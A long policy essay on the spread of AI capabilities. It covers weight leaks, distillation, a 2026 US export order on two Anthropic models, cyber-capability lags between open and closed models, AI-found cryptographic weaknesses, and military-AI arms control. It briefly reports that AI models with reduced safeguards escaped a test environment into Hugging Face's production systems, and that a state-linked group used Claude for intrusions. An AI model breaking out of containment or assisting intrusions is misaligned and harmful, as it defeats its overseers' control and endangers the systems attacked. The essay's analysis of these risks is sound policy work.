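Chips are hard to make and fairly easy to count, but a trained AI model is a computer file. Its abilities are in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on one portable hard drive. In June 2026 the United States nevertheless put export controls on two American models, but it withdrew the controls 18 days later.

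### How a model's abilities spread

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole model, but few such thefts are public. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for sharing AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies. Those secrets concerned Google's data centres, not the weights of a model. Weights have leaked, however. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within two weeks somebody had posted it on a public forum. A thief can use a stolen model indefinitely, but will struggle to build the next one without the people who made the original.

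Some developers publish their models' weights. Users of such an open-weight model can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and nobody can take it away from them. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, and users can often remove any refusals the developer trained into it.

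The makers of the strongest models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access. This protects the weights, but a hostile customer can still use the model. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign by a group that it linked to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group did not need years to adopt the technology, as an air force does with a new fighter. But because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could see what the group was doing.

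A customer can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The copy gains some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost, but only those that show up in the answers.

Finally, withholding a model does not stop another developer from reaching the same level through its own research. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. It averaged 71.4 per cent on the hardest set of AISI's cyber tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos, according to Digital Today.

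Rediscovery also gets cheaper with time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes this the centre of her argument (Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). The cost of training the very best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a level that somebody has already reached falls steeply. Suppose it falls by a factor k each year. A developer that can spend only 1/R of what the leader spent will reach the leader's level after

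t = ln R / ln k

years. If the cost falls fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget needs about 17 months, and one with a thousandth needs a little over four years. Halving a rival's budget adds only five months, however large or small that budget was. The fivefold figure is invented, and the formula assumes that the follower knows roughly how the leader did it. Even so, five months is close to the delay that chip controls seem to have caused in China's best models.

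### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that ordinary customers could use, as eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* explains. It had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

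The government did not publish its reasons. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. According to the statement, the model found a few minor, already known flaws in the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, and other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. The statement also says that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a broad bypass, though it concedes that someone probably will eventually. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but the government has published nothing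 that contradicts its account.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic described the first recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

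### The legal power behind the order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, its way of privately telling a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two powers, one to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security and one to control exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

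Neither fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, yet the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. The department had also never treated a model as controlled technology. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 covered only weights, and Anthropic was letting people use a model over the internet without sending anyone its weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had no such power.

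One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order within three weeks, probably too soon for a court to decide whether it was lawful. The department could therefore issue a similar order again.

Just Security also asks why only Anthropic received such a letter. In February the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, and some observers suspected a grudge. There is no proof of that, but a secret order against only one firm encourages the suspicion.

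### What the order gained and what it cost

The government did gain from the controls. They ended after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Anthropic agreed to work with officials on standards for testing models. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 also suggests that developers had become more willing to consult the government before a launch. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for such consultation, so the letter may only have sped it up.

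There is no public evidence that the order stopped an attack. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, attackers could simply have used another model.

The harms are easier to see. Fable's users lost it for 19 days. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost it without warning or any contractual remedy. On its face, the order also covered Britain's AISI, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards. Worst of all, the defenders Anthropic had chosen to receive Mythos 5 lost access to it for two weeks, and the exemption that followed went to American organisations.

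Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that every country without a leading AI developer now has to plan for losing access. Few can build their own models, since the United States and China hold most of the computing power and the cost of training the strongest models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. So Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access, pooling resources within regions, and keeping open-weight models in reserve. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. American refusals to sell armed drones sent buyers to China, and the June order gave allies a reason to look there for AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a Chinese open-weight model, which gives it one advantage over a better American model.

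### How far behind the open-weight models are

Withholding a model delays the spread of its capabilities only until an open-weight model matches them. AISI measured this lag for cyber capabilities in mid-2026. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks. On a longer simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model from seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI regards the longer test as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models.

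Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared it with closed American models. One test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome.

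| Test | Best American closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Full completions in ten attempts | 6 to 7 | 1 | Not stated |
| ExploitBench score | Significantly higher | 32% | 24% |
| Tasks with the most severe result, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |

The size of the lag depends on the test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that no public model had completed its simulated attack on a company. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack twice in ten attempts in April, and Kimi K3 did so once in July. With only ten attempts, one success and two are practically the same result, so the lag on this test was about three months. However, Kimi K3 had not caught up on the most severe ExploitBench result.

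The comparison also overstates what ordinary customers can do with the closed American models. The institutes switched off the safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A criminal may therefore find the weaker model more useful. It may also be cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long run at about $85 for a closed Claude model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

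These results are weak evidence about nuclear forces, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the evaluators gave the models their initial access. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, no model got through a separate simulation of an industrial control system. Kimi K3 is a greater threat to hospitals, schools and small companies than to a missile command. The danger to stability is less direct. Chyba asked whether the victim of an attack could tell who was responsible. That gets harder when any government or gang can run the same downloaded model, so during a crisis a state might blame its rival for an attack by criminals.

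### Copied answers

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the companies have collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges since late 2024. They reached the models partly through resellers that hide their customers' locations. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think Beijing probably knows about it.

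Distillation on this scale very likely happens, since OpenAI and Anthropic both made similar accusations earlier in the year. The agencies' stronger claims deserve some caution, because they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes one that OpenAI gives away.

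The amount of distilled data is also small. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. A small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions, but it cannot replace the earlier training. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had closed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which fits the token counts better.

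The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had fewer than 20 days to collect Fable's answers and train on them, which is possible if it used them only in the last stage of training. If so, the June order interrupted the copying for 19 days, a benefit that seems to have been unplanned.

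Distillation may also have limits that help defenders. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's poor exploit scores. A public model with safeguards refuses most requests for exploits, so a model trained on its answers learns little about writing them. The agencies' list of what Moonshot took includes software engineering and mathematics but no cyber skills, which fits this explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

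Distillation is hard to stop because a copier looks much like a heavy customer. The agencies advise companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that an earlier American plan would worry Chinese laboratories. A company could sharply reduce distillation by selling only to customers it has checked, but it would lose business and leave more of the world market to open-weight models.

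### What to do with a few months

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for permanently keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. They would track advanced chips, guard the weights of capable models, and build in safeguards against misuse. (Their proposal to deter rival governments by threatening to sabotage AI projects addresses a different problem.) The case for restricting access is that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, somebody is sure to try, and one success could kill thousands or millions.

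Toner accepts nearly all of this but rejects the remedy. A policy can target either the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any moment, or a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. Chip controls can work at the frontier, which always needs huge computing clusters. They fail to contain a fixed capability because the computing power it requires keeps falling, until a laptop is enough. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, so inspectors who at first watched enrichment plants would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

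Toner proposes using the delay instead of trying to make it permanent. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments can lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread a little and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that work on defences can start sooner. Toner admits that the buffer will be too short if several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, or if hospitals and utilities cannot change fast enough.

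Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written before the June order. They call nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on one chokepoint, which a single discovery that made training cheaper could break. They would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find software flaws far faster than people do. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes can be painful. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines.

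They also worry about what enforcement would require. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June order did all three. They fear that governments would go on to license every release and ban open-weight models, because weaker controls would let the technology spread. They raise the weakest point in their case themselves. Resilience needs money from Congress, cooperation among agencies and work by thousands of local bodies. The American government is bad at organizing this, but it can issue an order to one company in an afternoon.

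*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) gives "resilience" a more definite meaning. It traces how a model's spread can lead to harmful use, then to a first harm and its wider effects, and sets out ways to interrupt each step. If someone planned to attack a hospital, police and sanctions might deter them (avoidance), updated software might keep them out (defence), and backups and paper records might keep the wards open if the attack succeeded (remedy). Governments would repeatedly assess risks, choose responses and carry them out as models improve. The framework does not show how much these measures cost or how long they take, and with a lag of four to seven months the timing is critical. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, but replacing the control equipment in a power grid takes years.

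The two sides partly agree. Toner supports short delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan have the better argument on cyberattacks, because the lag is already short and defenders can use the same models. Biological weapons are a harder case, because one failure could be catastrophic and defenders cannot patch people against a new virus as they can patch software. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can guard those instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is also a form of prevention, and it would probably work for longer than restricting access to a model's weights.

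### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tested the idea of a buffer on a large scale in April 2026. It reported that its model Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Under Project Glasswing, it withheld the model from the public and gave selected partners access so they could find and repair flaws first.

The partners' lead was short. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest tasks within the month, although OpenAI sold it with safeguards. The partners had about two months before Anthropic sold Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public in June, also with safeguards. They had somewhat longer before an unrestricted model of that quality became available. Kimi K3, which anyone could download by the end of July, was weaker.

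Two months is enough to repair many flaws in operating systems and browsers, where one company's repair protects hundreds of millions of people. The delay helps other organisations much less. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and unpatched software, and that AI may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient" for this reason, and want the same help for schools, hospitals and power grids.

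The June order then showed how prevention can hinder adaptation. Glasswing depended on defenders having the strongest model before attackers did, and the order denied defenders that model for two weeks.

A model withheld from the public can still cause harm. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's most capable models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test, and argue that rules about public release do not cover this kind of failure. Hugging Face fought off the intrusion partly with open-weight models, according to The Decoder, so open release helped the defence in this case.

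### The weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Most secure traffic on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the factors of a very large number. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so America's standards agency, NIST, has published "post-quantum" standards based on other problems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt them by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

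On 2 December 2026 American agencies announced that AI companies had made a discovery affecting cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new cryptographic standards. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had told the government first, and they restricted access to the findings and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that they would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of in several years.

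This is a better model for withholding than the June order. The people who had the dangerous knowledge chose to hold it back, they told the government in time to act, and the defence already existed. Organisations can adopt the new standards without knowing what the weakness is.

The timetable is still tight. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why. Let X be the number of years that a message must stay secret, Y the years until its sender moves to safer encryption, and Z the years until an enemy can break the old kind. If

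X + Y > Z

some secrets will get out, because an enemy can record messages now and read them later. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. For a message that must stay secret for ten years, an agency that moves in 2030 is exposed if a break comes within about 14 years. One that moves in mid-2027 is exposed if it comes within about ten and a half. Moving sooner protects only the messages that nobody has sent yet.

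Few people can estimate Z. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government have revealed whether the findings break the affected algorithms or only weaken some of their underlying assumptions. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to act quickly. The NSA still accepts a larger version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, as a stopgap, which suggests that the findings do not break it completely.

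Partial disclosure led to days of rumours that banks and much of the internet were about to become insecure. A separate discovery added to the confusion. In late November Anthropic had published a paper on theoretical weaknesses in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, and many readers assumed that the government was referring to it. Anthropic and OpenAI say the two discoveries are unrelated. NIST (2026) has examined the published results and remains confident in its standards. Still, the timing is awkward, because AI has lowered confidence in some of the new standards just as everyone is being urged to adopt them quickly.

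It is also unclear how long the secret will last. Two laboratories found the weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could too, and every other laboratory now knows from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find. But a mathematical discovery by the strongest unreleased models may be harder to repeat than the tasks AISI measured, so the lag of four to seven months is a poor guide. If the secret lasted a year or two, it would help the companies, which plan to finish in 2027, far more than it would help a government agency with a 2030 deadline.

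Russia and China now know that Washington has learned of a weakness in cryptography they may be using. They cannot tell which systems it affects or whether American spies can exploit it, and Chyba warned that a state tends to assume the worst about progress it cannot see. But they can use the same remedy, since NIST's standards are public. Adopting those standards, or developing equivalents, would make their communications safer without threatening anyone else's.

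## Military AI after it has spread: norms, confidence-building and arms control

A government can adopt new encryption on its own, but most other ways of containing a technology require some agreement with rivals. For military AI, that agreement would have to cover systems that governments already use. The American military's Maven system picks out possible targets in satellite and drone images, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, though the army denied using AI to identify terrorists. Chinese military institutes are trying out DeepSeek's models. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet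 widespread.

### Declarations, summits and votes

The broadest commitments are voluntary. In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The UN General Assembly has also passed several resolutions on military AI.

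| Step | Who joined | What it asks of states |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, but not China, Russia or India | Testing, training, senior oversight, an off switch |
| REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | A general call for responsible use |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states, including the United States but not China | Human control over nuclear use, among other principles |
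| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 in favour; Russia and North Korea against | To apply international law to military AI and submit their views |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, late 2025 | More than 110 in favour; the United States and Russia against | To keep human control over nuclear weapons |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present, but neither the United States nor China | Human responsibility, testing, information-sharing |

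The summits on military AI have lost the support of China and the United States, the states that matter most. China endorsed the first summit's text but not the second's, and the United States had also dropped out by 2026. The first version of the American declaration called for human control over nuclear decisions, the issue closest to strategic stability, but the final version did not.

There is little evidence that any of these texts changed what armed forces do. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and updated it a month before the declaration came out, so American practice shaped the declaration more than the reverse. Endorsing states met in 2024 and set up working groups to compare their procedures, which may help smaller armed forces that have no procedures of their own. But most of these states are American allies, and a nuclear crisis between the United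 States and its allies is unlikely.

A more direct test of Washington's attitude to outside limits came early in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate conventional weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Seven states, with Austria and Brazil among the leaders, proposed that the convention's review conference in November launch negotiations.

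JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide at the end whether it should be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The Swiss chairman called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

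The United States has hardened its position, voting for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. The 98 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. Even members may abandon such a norm when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian invasion.

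A treaty on autonomous weapons might still protect civilians, but it would have less effect on stability between nuclear powers, because the negotiators are mainly concerned with machines that kill people on the battlefield. The treaty would probably not cover software that tracks missile launchers or advises a president during an alert.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not.

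Skeptics can fairly say that the statement required no sacrifice. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles, and neither can check the other's command system. The statement also leaves out early warning and advice to leaders, where AI is more likely to be used and could mislead the human who makes the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz identified a temptation to make nuclear threats more credible by automating them. The statement may still help counter that temptation, because a government that has promised human control can't easily advertise that it has given it up.

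American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but agreed on nothing. Talks resumed under President Trump, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both sides also endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their official accounts and found that the two sides meant different things by it.

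In September, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The work on crisis communications may turn out to be more useful. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said what kind of incident would be serious enough for the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. At about the same time, Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

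Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link, while the second would allow almost everything that armed forces do with AI now. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

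A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Three summits in seven months are a start, but officials who will still be in their posts in five years need the habit more than presidents do.

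### Why AI resists arms control

Distrust between Washington and Beijing is only one obstacle. Washington and Moscow distrusted each other deeply in the 1970s, yet they limited their missiles. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think technology itself makes some agreements much harder than others, and they explain the difference with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. If the uses look alike, a rival needs closer inspection to catch cheating. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If it has spread widely, an inspector checking one thing will see many others, including military weaknesses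 and trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 weapons technologies since the sixteenth century. Some changed so much over time that they count as more than one case, which makes 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States can reach agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, tanks and aircraft. States reach agreements but restrict inspections or rely on their own intelligence. |
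| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear material. States sometimes accept intrusive inspections, because these reveal little else. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. Only biological weapons have a treaty, and it has no inspectors. |

Limits on missiles became easier to negotiate once military missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flight and for war. The United States wanted inspections, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had become bigger and stood on open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries then agreed to the first limits.

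Early satellites did one job each, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

The theory has limits. Five cases are too few to prove that agreement is impossible when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and politics can spoil a deal over any technology. Vaynman and Volpe also left AI out of their 24 technologies because they excluded those that only improve other weapons. But AI has both of the features that cause trouble. Software that helps a farm drone find weeds is not very different from software that helps an attack drone find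 tanks, and a new file can quickly turn one machine into the other. Close inspection would also be dangerous for the owner, because a rival with a copy of a targeting model could search it for the patterns of paint or heat that make it miss.

This helps to explain why Montgomery is more hopeful about 3D printing, which produces physical objects. A state can show visitors which machines it has bought, which metal powders it uses and what it prints, and inspectors already visit the nuclear plants where printed parts would cause most concern. Showing a visitor a drone does not reveal how autonomous it is. Printing's advantage may shrink as it spreads through more industries and inspections start to expose more secrets, but inspectors will still be able to recognise a printed centrifuge by sight.

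The large data centres that train the biggest models are the most visible part of AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors check. The chips in these data centres could record how much work they have done, but the same records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites work for the armed forces.

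Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what monitors see, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement will then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI worsens this cycle because it can extract more secrets from the same records. Something similar happened in 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

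Daley suggests designing records that prove compliance and reveal as little else as possible, then having both sides test them before any negotiation. This is sensible preparation, but it would address only part of the problem. Monitoring large training runs might give warning of a rival's next major advance in general AI, but it would miss a drone's targeting software, which can be trained on a modest number of chips.

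### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

Confidence-building avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't limit weapons. Its best-documented success involved American and Soviet warships, which in the 1960s followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and pointed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships on consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

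The two navies signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Its main rules were simple:

- Ships keep clear of the other side's formations and do not hinder their manoeuvres.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side.
- Captains signal their intentions with an agreed code.
- Each side gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.
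- Naval attachés exchange information about incidents, and senior officers meet every year to review them.

The agreement set no limit on the number of ships, their weapons or where they could sail. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, and the agreement left captains to judge the distance.

By American counts, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Both navies also mostly followed the rules in October 1973, when Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria and some 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. Better relations in the 1970s probably explain part of the decline, but incidents did not return to their old level even though relations were terrible by 1983.

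The agreement could not settle the two governments' dispute over the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters, which led Soviet ships to deliberately bump two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988.

The United States has tried similar arrangements with China, with worse results. The two countries signed a consultation agreement on maritime safety in 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Beijing objects to American patrols near its coast, and rules that made those patrols safer would also make them easier. The Soviet navy, by contrast, sailed the same oceans as the American navy and had as much to lose from a collision. Confidence-building works when both sides want to avoid accidents, and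 China seems to have found some risk useful.

### Rules for encounters with machines

Some researchers want a version of the 1972 agreement for AI. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. They and others have also suggested several further measures:

- Signals or markings that show when a vehicle is operating autonomously.
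- Areas, such as the waters around disputed islands, that autonomous weapons may not enter.
- Public descriptions of how each military tests its AI systems.
- A ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.
- Joint exercises in which officials work through an imagined AI accident.

Norms and confidence-building measures could fill gaps in existing rules. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, within sight of the ship operating it. China said it had been removing a hazard to shipping and returned the drone five days later. States had not agreed whether an uncrewed vehicle had the same protection as a ship. With an armed drone, each side would also need to know whether it might shoot back and who had made that decision.

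Rules on conduct are easier to verify than limits on software, because a rival can see whether a drone boat kept its distance without inspecting its code. Rules for how autonomous vehicles behave therefore look more achievable than any treaty on AI itself. They could not cover AI used inside a headquarters, where a rival sees only the resulting decisions. A ban on uncrewed nuclear weapons would conflict with Russia's plans for the Poseidon torpedo, if the weapon is real.

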